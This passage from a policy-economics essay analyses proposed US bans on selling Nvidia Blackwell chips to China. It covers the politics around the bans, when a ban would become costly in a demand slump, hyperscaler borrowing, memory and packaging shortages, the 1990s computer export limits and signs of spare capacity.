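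The version now headed for the defence bill goes further. Eastland reports that it would stop sales of chips as powerful as Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also covers remote access to chips in foreign data centres. Unlike GAIN AI, it applies whether or not an American buyer wants the chips, and it helps American buyers only by removing competing Chinese buyers.

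On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to add the act and two others to the defence bill. Of those two, the Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the MATCH Act would limit what ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron can sell to China. None of the three is law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

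The ban on Blackwell sales would cost Nvidia little at first. Mathur (2026) notes in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* that the administration has already refused to allow them, and Nvidia's forecast includes no Chinese data-centre sales. But the ban would take away the president's option to offer Blackwells to Beijing in a trade negotiation, and Nvidia's hope that he might.

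### Who wants what?

Nvidia's best argument is that keeping it out of China gives the market to Chinese competitors and pushes developers there towards those competitors' software. Nvidia called GAIN AI an attempt "to solve a problem that does not exist", since American customers didn't want the chips it was selling to China. That claim was largely true of the H20, but much less so of newly made H200s. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang agreed that the most advanced chips should go to American companies.

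The administration has been divided over chip sales to China. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told BNN Bloomberg in 2025 that "economic pragmatists" were winning out over the China hawks. The pragmatists' strongest argument is that China is building its own chips regardless, so the United States might as well earn money from an older product and keep Chinese developers dependent on it. Kessler said in January that controlled H200 sales would strengthen American technology, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Trump has supported selling the H200 but not Blackwell or Rubin chips. The November rule suggests that the hawks have since gained influence.

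Republicans are divided in the same way. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee and wrote the AI OVERWATCH Act, argued publicly in January with David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Mast opposed selling H200s to China, and Sacks endorsed a post that said the bill would limit the president's authority. The activist Laura Loomer warned that the bill would let a Democratic Congress approve sales that Trump wanted to stop, but the bill as introduced only let Congress block licences.

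Many Democrats also want stricter controls. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three measures in the defence bill, wants to keep both chips and chipmaking machines from China. A ban on chips alone would give Chinese chipmakers a protected market and leave them the equipment to supply it, which is the strongest reason for restricting both. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy has added to support for controls in both parties, and that Democrats will control both houses from January.

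Think tanks disagree mainly about what would happen to the chips and the money. ITIF stresses that American companies need foreign revenue to pay for research. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that China is so short of computing power that every imported chip matters. The Center for Strategic and International Studies has published the view that selling H200s to China takes little supply from American customers, but one of its advisers, Gregory Allen, told Transformer that every chip Nvidia would have sold to China since 2022 "would have come at the expense of customers elsewhere".

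Allen's claim overlooks the unsold H200s that Nvidia held in late 2025, but it fits Blackwell chips well.

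## When would restricting sales become expensive?

A ban on selling to China costs Nvidia little as long as buyers elsewhere would take every chip it can make at the price it charges. That will stop being true if those buyers want fewer chips, if factories catch up with demand, or if customers switch to another vendor.

In the earlier model, the cost of restricting sales could appear suddenly. The vendor can make 3 million chips a year and charges $35,000 each, a price at which buyers want 5 million. Suppose demand falls by the same percentage in both markets, while the vendor's price and capacity don't change.

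| Fall in demand | Chips wanted in the open market | Chips wanted in both markets | Vendor's loss from a ban | National loss from a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 million | 5.0 million | None | Gain of $4.9 billion |
| 20% | 3.2 million | 4.0 million | None | Gain of $2.3 billion |
| 30% | 2.8 million | 3.5 million | $5 billion | $4.3 billion |
| 40% | 2.4 million | 3.0 million | $15 billion | $15 billion |
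| 50% | 2.0 million | 2.5 million | $12.5 billion | $12.5 billion |

The ban costs the vendor nothing until demand has fallen by a quarter, because until then it still has a queue of other buyers for its chips. The loss then rises to a peak of $15 billion, and shrinks in a deeper slump because restricted buyers also want fewer chips. A vendor that had already committed to paying for its parts, as Nvidia often does, would lose about $19 billion if demand fell by 40%, even after cutting its price to sell more chips at home.

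A one-third increase in capacity would clear the open market's queue, just as a 25% fall in demand would. In the real market, capacity and demand are both growing very fast, so the shortage will end once capacity has grown faster than demand for long enough.

Memory makers recently lost Chinese orders for two products, but had other buyers waiting for only one of them. Chinese cloud companies cut their 2027 orders for solid-state drives because they couldn't get enough GPUs, according to the research firm TrendForce, cited in udn's *集邦下修2027年記憶體產值預估 NAND價格轉跌、DRAM漲幅收斂* (2026). North American orders didn't grow enough to replace them, and TrendForce expects a glut of flash memory, which these drives use. The Chinese companies also ordered less DRAM for servers, but North American buyers immediately took the freed-up supply. The comparison is imperfect because phone and PC makers are also buying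 less flash.

### Can buyers keep borrowing?

The largest buyers used to pay for data centres out of their profits. Between 2022 and 2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent 45% of the cash from their operations on capital investment. ICICI Bank expects that share to reach 90% in 2026 and 104% in 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *Reverse Crowding Out* (2026). The companies are borrowing to make up the difference.

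On 26 November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described this financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank estimated that hyperscalers would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Hyperscalers owe more than $4 trillion, including commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets, such as guarantees for separate companies that build data centres. The Bank warned that these commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations for AI revenue.

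The Bank of England was describing a risk rather than forecasting a slump. The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reported that share indices had fallen by about 4% to 6% in three months, but that the damage to other markets was limited.

Smaller cloud companies are in more trouble. CoreWeave, the best known of them, leases data-centre space for 15 years or more, fills it with Nvidia chips and rents it out on shorter contracts. In October its bonds crashed, and investors put its chance of default at more than 60%, according to The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom*. In the third quarter, the company earned $207 million from its operations and paid $846 million in interest (CoreWeave, 2026).

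CoreWeave had plenty of customers, however. It raised its prices by 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) reported that rents for CoreWeave's older Nvidia chips rose 30% to 50% in one quarter.

Demand for Nvidia's chips can fall while demand for computing is still rising. If a cloud company can't borrow, it can't buy chips, however many customers it has. In a credit crunch, Nvidia would lose orders unless richer companies took the chips. With fewer new data centres, the existing ones would become more valuable, and the price of renting their chips might go up.

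Nvidia would also bear some of its customers' losses. It has agreed to buy any computing power that CoreWeave can't sell until April 2032, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*. CoreWeave expects customer prepayments and partners such as Nvidia to fund most of its spending in 2027. In a slump, Nvidia could therefore lose chip sales while paying for idle chips it had already sold.

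The research firm Gartner predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently. It calculates that data-centre operators need $8.5 trillion to cover their costs through 2030, while AI will bring in only $3.6 trillion. But a larger company that bought a failed neocloud might keep ordering chips for it.

### Will spending peak?

Forecasters expect 2027 to be another very strong year. TrendForce expects nine large American and Chinese cloud companies to raise their capital spending by 60%, to more than $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. ICICI Bank's forecast covers only the five American companies but extends beyond 2027.

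| Year | Capital spending | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $729 billion | |
| 2027 | $1,069 billion | 47% |
| 2028 | $1,184 billion | 11% |
| 2029 | $1,172 billion | −1% |
| 2030 | $1,213 billion | 3% |

In this forecast, spending growth slows sharply in 2028 and nearly stops after that, though spending never falls much. The slowdown alone could create spare capacity, because chipmakers are building plants for a market that keeps growing quickly.

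Such forecasts have a poor record, though. By August 2026, analysts had raised their estimates of the five companies' 2027 spending by an average of 183% from their first estimates, according to Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026). The usual revision over the past decade was 33%. Forecasts for 2029 are probably unreliable too.

Nvidia's Colette Kress said on 1 December that she saw no data suggesting a peak in 2027 or 2028, according to udn. Customers choose sites and arrange electricity years in advance, and are already working out how much power later generations of chips will need. Before making a deal with a neocloud, Nvidia checks when the building will be ready, whether the neocloud can pay for the equipment and who will rent it.

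Plans like these are good evidence of what customers intend, but not of whether they will still have the money in 2028. Companies that fear a shortage also tend to plan early and generously. Some projects are already late. CNA's *CoreWeave raises revenue forecast as AI demand defies growing doubts* (2026) reports hints of delays and slower spending growth in the hyperscalers' recent results. Oracle's large data-centre project in Wisconsin now looks unlikely to open before 2029, a year before the company has to repay the debt on it.

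More efficient AI models are a less convincing threat to chip demand. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its cheap R1 model in January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% because investors thought the world would need fewer chips. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, found that demand for AI chips didn't decline over the next eighteen months. People used AI more as it became cheaper.

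### When will new plants catch up?

Packaging could catch up as early as 2027, if TSMC expands as planned. Intel also expects to expand production of its competing packaging technology in time for customers' 2027 products, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. Wafers will probably take longer. TSMC normally stops expanding production on a process once it reaches the target, but it made an exception for 3nm, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026). One new 3nm plant should open in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, and most of the others will follow in late 2027 and 2028.

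Forecasts of when the memory shortage will end differ by several years. SK Hynix expects it to last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Micron's chief executive expects supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and has no "line of sight" to when it will match demand (VGC, 2026, *Memory maker warns shortages will get worse in 2027*). The shortage is expected to last partly because manufacturing has become more complex, which slows down new plants (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*).

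Outside researchers expect the shortage to ease sooner. The consultancy Sigmaintell thinks the gap between supply and demand will narrow significantly in 2027 and that the market could shrink in 2029 (Chiang, 2026). TrendForce expects prices for ordinary DRAM to start falling in early 2028, or in the last quarter of 2027 if demand weakens (udn, *DRAM漲價潮恐反轉！*, 2026). TrendForce's pessimistic case assumes that neoclouds cut their investment and the United States widens its export controls. The brokerage GF Securities forecasts that DRAM prices will halve, from $16 a gigabyte in 2027 to $8 in 2028 (TechRadar, *Ready for a return to 'pre-AI pricing' with RAM?*, 2026).

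Memory makers can charge more if customers believe the shortage will last. The head of the computer maker Acer has accused them of exaggerating it for this reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (2026). But customers are committing money as though the shortage will last. Micron has sold over 75% of its planned output for its 2027 financial year, and buyers have pledged $32 billion under long-term agreements, some of which run through 2031, according to The Tribune's *Global memory deficit set to prolong Korean chip supercycle through 2028* (2026).

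TrendForce's forecast covers ordinary DRAM, not the high-bandwidth memory used in accelerators. A fall in ordinary DRAM prices would give memory makers a reason to switch more wafers to high-bandwidth memory. Accelerator makers might get more of that memory several months after ordinary DRAM prices started falling.

### How earlier memory shortages ended

*Memory Mania*, a history of the memory industry from SemiAnalysis (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026), reports that past booms usually peaked within one or two years. In 1993 the spread of Windows roughly quadrupled the memory in a typical PC, and prices rose sharply. Companies announced about 50 new plants in 1995 and 1996, and engineers were getting more usable memory out of every wafer. By 1996 the shortage had become a glut, and prices had fallen by more than 60%.

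The boom of 2010 ended even faster. The contract price of one common chip fell 46% between the first half of that year and November. During the pandemic, customers placed double and triple orders. Stocks of unsold memory then reached 31 weeks' worth in early 2023, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. Memory was in short supply again two years later.

Memory gluts get deep because a memory maker can't recover what it spent on a plant by closing it, so it keeps producing as long as the price covers its running costs. It also keeps upgrading its manufacturing process, which adds supply even if it builds no new plants. Samsung's newest process gets about 70% more memory from a wafer than one from two generations earlier.

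Patel and colleagues expect the current boom to be bigger and longer than its predecessors because few producers are left and upgrades add less than they used to. Memory density roughly doubled over the past decade, compared with a hundredfold increase per decade at the industry's peak. These are good reasons to expect supply to respond more slowly, but Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38* forecasts a 50% increase in DRAM capacity between 2026 and 2028, more than six months earlier than Counterpoint had expected.

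A memory glut would end what looks like the longest-lasting of the three shortages, but it wouldn't by itself leave Nvidia with spare capacity, because wafers or packaging could still limit the company's output.

### What if customers switch to other chips?

Nvidia could run out of waiting customers while accelerators are still scarce, because hyperscalers can fill racks with their own chips instead of Nvidia's. Shipments of Google's TPUs, for example, doubled in the third quarter of 2026. If Nvidia had no customers waiting, it might want its Chinese customers back, even though another American company would readily use the wafers and memory needed to supply them.

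In that situation, a ban would cost Nvidia a lot and the country fairly little. A government estimating the national cost should therefore check whether the whole industry has idle capacity, which one vendor's order book doesn't show. The national cost would be higher if the customers had gone to Huawei, but Huawei will have few chips to export before about 2030.

### What would vendors ask for in a slump?

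A vendor with more orders than it can fill has little to gain from a new market this year, while one with idle capacity earns extra profit on every sale. Nvidia's two successes in Washington fit this pattern. The US government allowed sales of the H20 and later the H200 to China when Nvidia had large unsold inventories of each. It has never allowed Blackwell sales there, and Blackwell chips have had a long backlog of orders. But the H20 and H200 were also weaker chips, and the government was negotiating with Beijing over trade, so Nvidia's unsold inventory may not have been the reason for either approval.

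Congress may soon pass a ban on Blackwell sales that would first be tested in a slump. The ban, now headed for the annual defence bill, would last at least 18 months. If it becomes law in December 2026, that minimum period will end in mid-2028, a few months after TrendForce expects memory prices to start falling. By then TSMC, the memory makers and their governments would also want customers for new plants, so Nvidia would not be alone in wanting more sales.

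The security benefit would shrink much less than the cost would grow. If China could buy chips equal to 5% of the world's computing power during a shortage, they would come out of the American share, which would fall from 72% to 67% while China's rose from 10% to 15%. By the earlier formula, with training computing growing fivefold a year, these sales would shorten China's delay by 3.6 months. With spare capacity, the United States would keep all its chips, and the same sales would shorten the delay by 3.0 months.

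The value of delaying China's AI also depends on the cause of the slump. The delay is probably worth less than people thought if customers stop buying because AI has disappointed them, but worth as much as before if chip factories have caught up with demand.

### Should licences follow the market?

A government could issue fewer licences in a shortage and more in a slump. The January 2026 rule for the H200 already does this in part, because an exporter can more easily certify that a Chinese order won't delay an American one when no American customers are waiting. But the rule's 50% cap has the opposite effect, because it depends on how many chips the vendor has shipped to American customers and stops growing when they stop buying.

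Flexible licences would avoid the largest losses and might also increase supply. A foundry that knew it could sell to China in a bad year would risk less by building a new plant, and American buyers could use that plant's capacity in the next boom.

The trouble with allowing sales during a slump is that if China bought a million accelerators in one bad year, it would still be using most of them when the shortage returned. A vendor could also create a surplus on purpose by ordering too many parts or quoting American customers high prices. Evidence of a real slump would come late because many customers order a year or more ahead.

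Nobody could plan around such licences either. Chinese companies would expect another cutoff in the next boom and keep moving to Huawei's chips, so the United States would give China computing power without keeping Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. A fixed schedule, such as a limit that rises by a set amount each year, would be less responsive to a slump, but everyone could plan around it.

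### Computer limits in the 1990s

The United States has had to loosen a performance limit before. In the 1990s the Commerce Department rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a forerunner of TPP. From the end of 1995 it let civilian buyers in countries including China, Russia and India get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without an individual licence. Presidents Clinton and Bush then raised the limit five times.

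| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 16 months. Ordinary processors were improving at a similar rate, and computer makers sold them by the million in shops worldwide. A buyer who wanted more power could add processors to a server or link several cheap machines together. Stanford researchers advised the government in 1995 that a limit can't work if it is set below the speed of computers too common to track. They expected that speed to reach about 7,000 MTOPS by around 1997.

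Politics also influenced the limits. The Cold War was over, the Western allies had dissolved their joint export-control body in 1994, and computer companies lobbied hard for higher limits. Congress wanted tighter controls after American computers turned up at a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In 1997 it required exporters to notify the government before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the same group of countries. Two years later an Apple desktop, the Power Mac G4, exceeded that threshold, and Apple ran an advertisement showing it surrounded by tanks.

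A fixed TPP limit has the same weakness, because it covers more of the market as chips improve. In October 2023 the 4,800 threshold covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, and Nvidia released a slightly slower version for China. The H200 rule made chips with a TPP of up to 21,000 eligible for case-by-case review, more than four times the original threshold.

However, accelerators are easier to control than 1990s computers were. Nvidia makes about 6 million a year, many of them cost $40,000 or more, and nearly all leading ones come from a single foundry. Computer makers could usually build more machines when orders came in, so every sale they lost abroad reduced their total sales. The 1990s case is therefore better evidence of what happens when controlled products become ordinary than of what happens when a shortage ends.

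### Signs of spare capacity

Several public figures should change before a vendor's revenue falls, because its revenue comes from orders that customers placed months earlier.

| Sign | What would suggest spare capacity | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead times | Vendors can fill new orders within weeks | Nvidia still has more orders than it can fill |
| Rental prices | Rents fall faster than a chip's age explains | Older chips up sharply, B300s down 7% from October to late November |
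| Inventories | Unsold stock grows faster than sales | About 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong |
| Prepayments | Suppliers can no longer get money in advance | Micron has $32 billion of customer pledges, and CoreWeave expects $9 billion in prepayments and deposits |
| Discounts | Vendors cut prices or offer easier terms | Nvidia's customers expect server prices to rise in early 2027 |

Some of these signs are easy to misread. The H200s in Hong Kong are there mainly because Beijing won't let them into mainland China. Rents can fall for a few weeks because one large data centre has opened, or rise because cloud companies can't borrow enough to build more data centres.

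Discounts may be the hardest sign of weakening demand to see, because a vendor can keep its official price and instead guarantee a customer's loan or promise to buy back unused computing power. Nvidia already does both. If these deals grow much faster than its sales, customers may no longer want the chips at full price.
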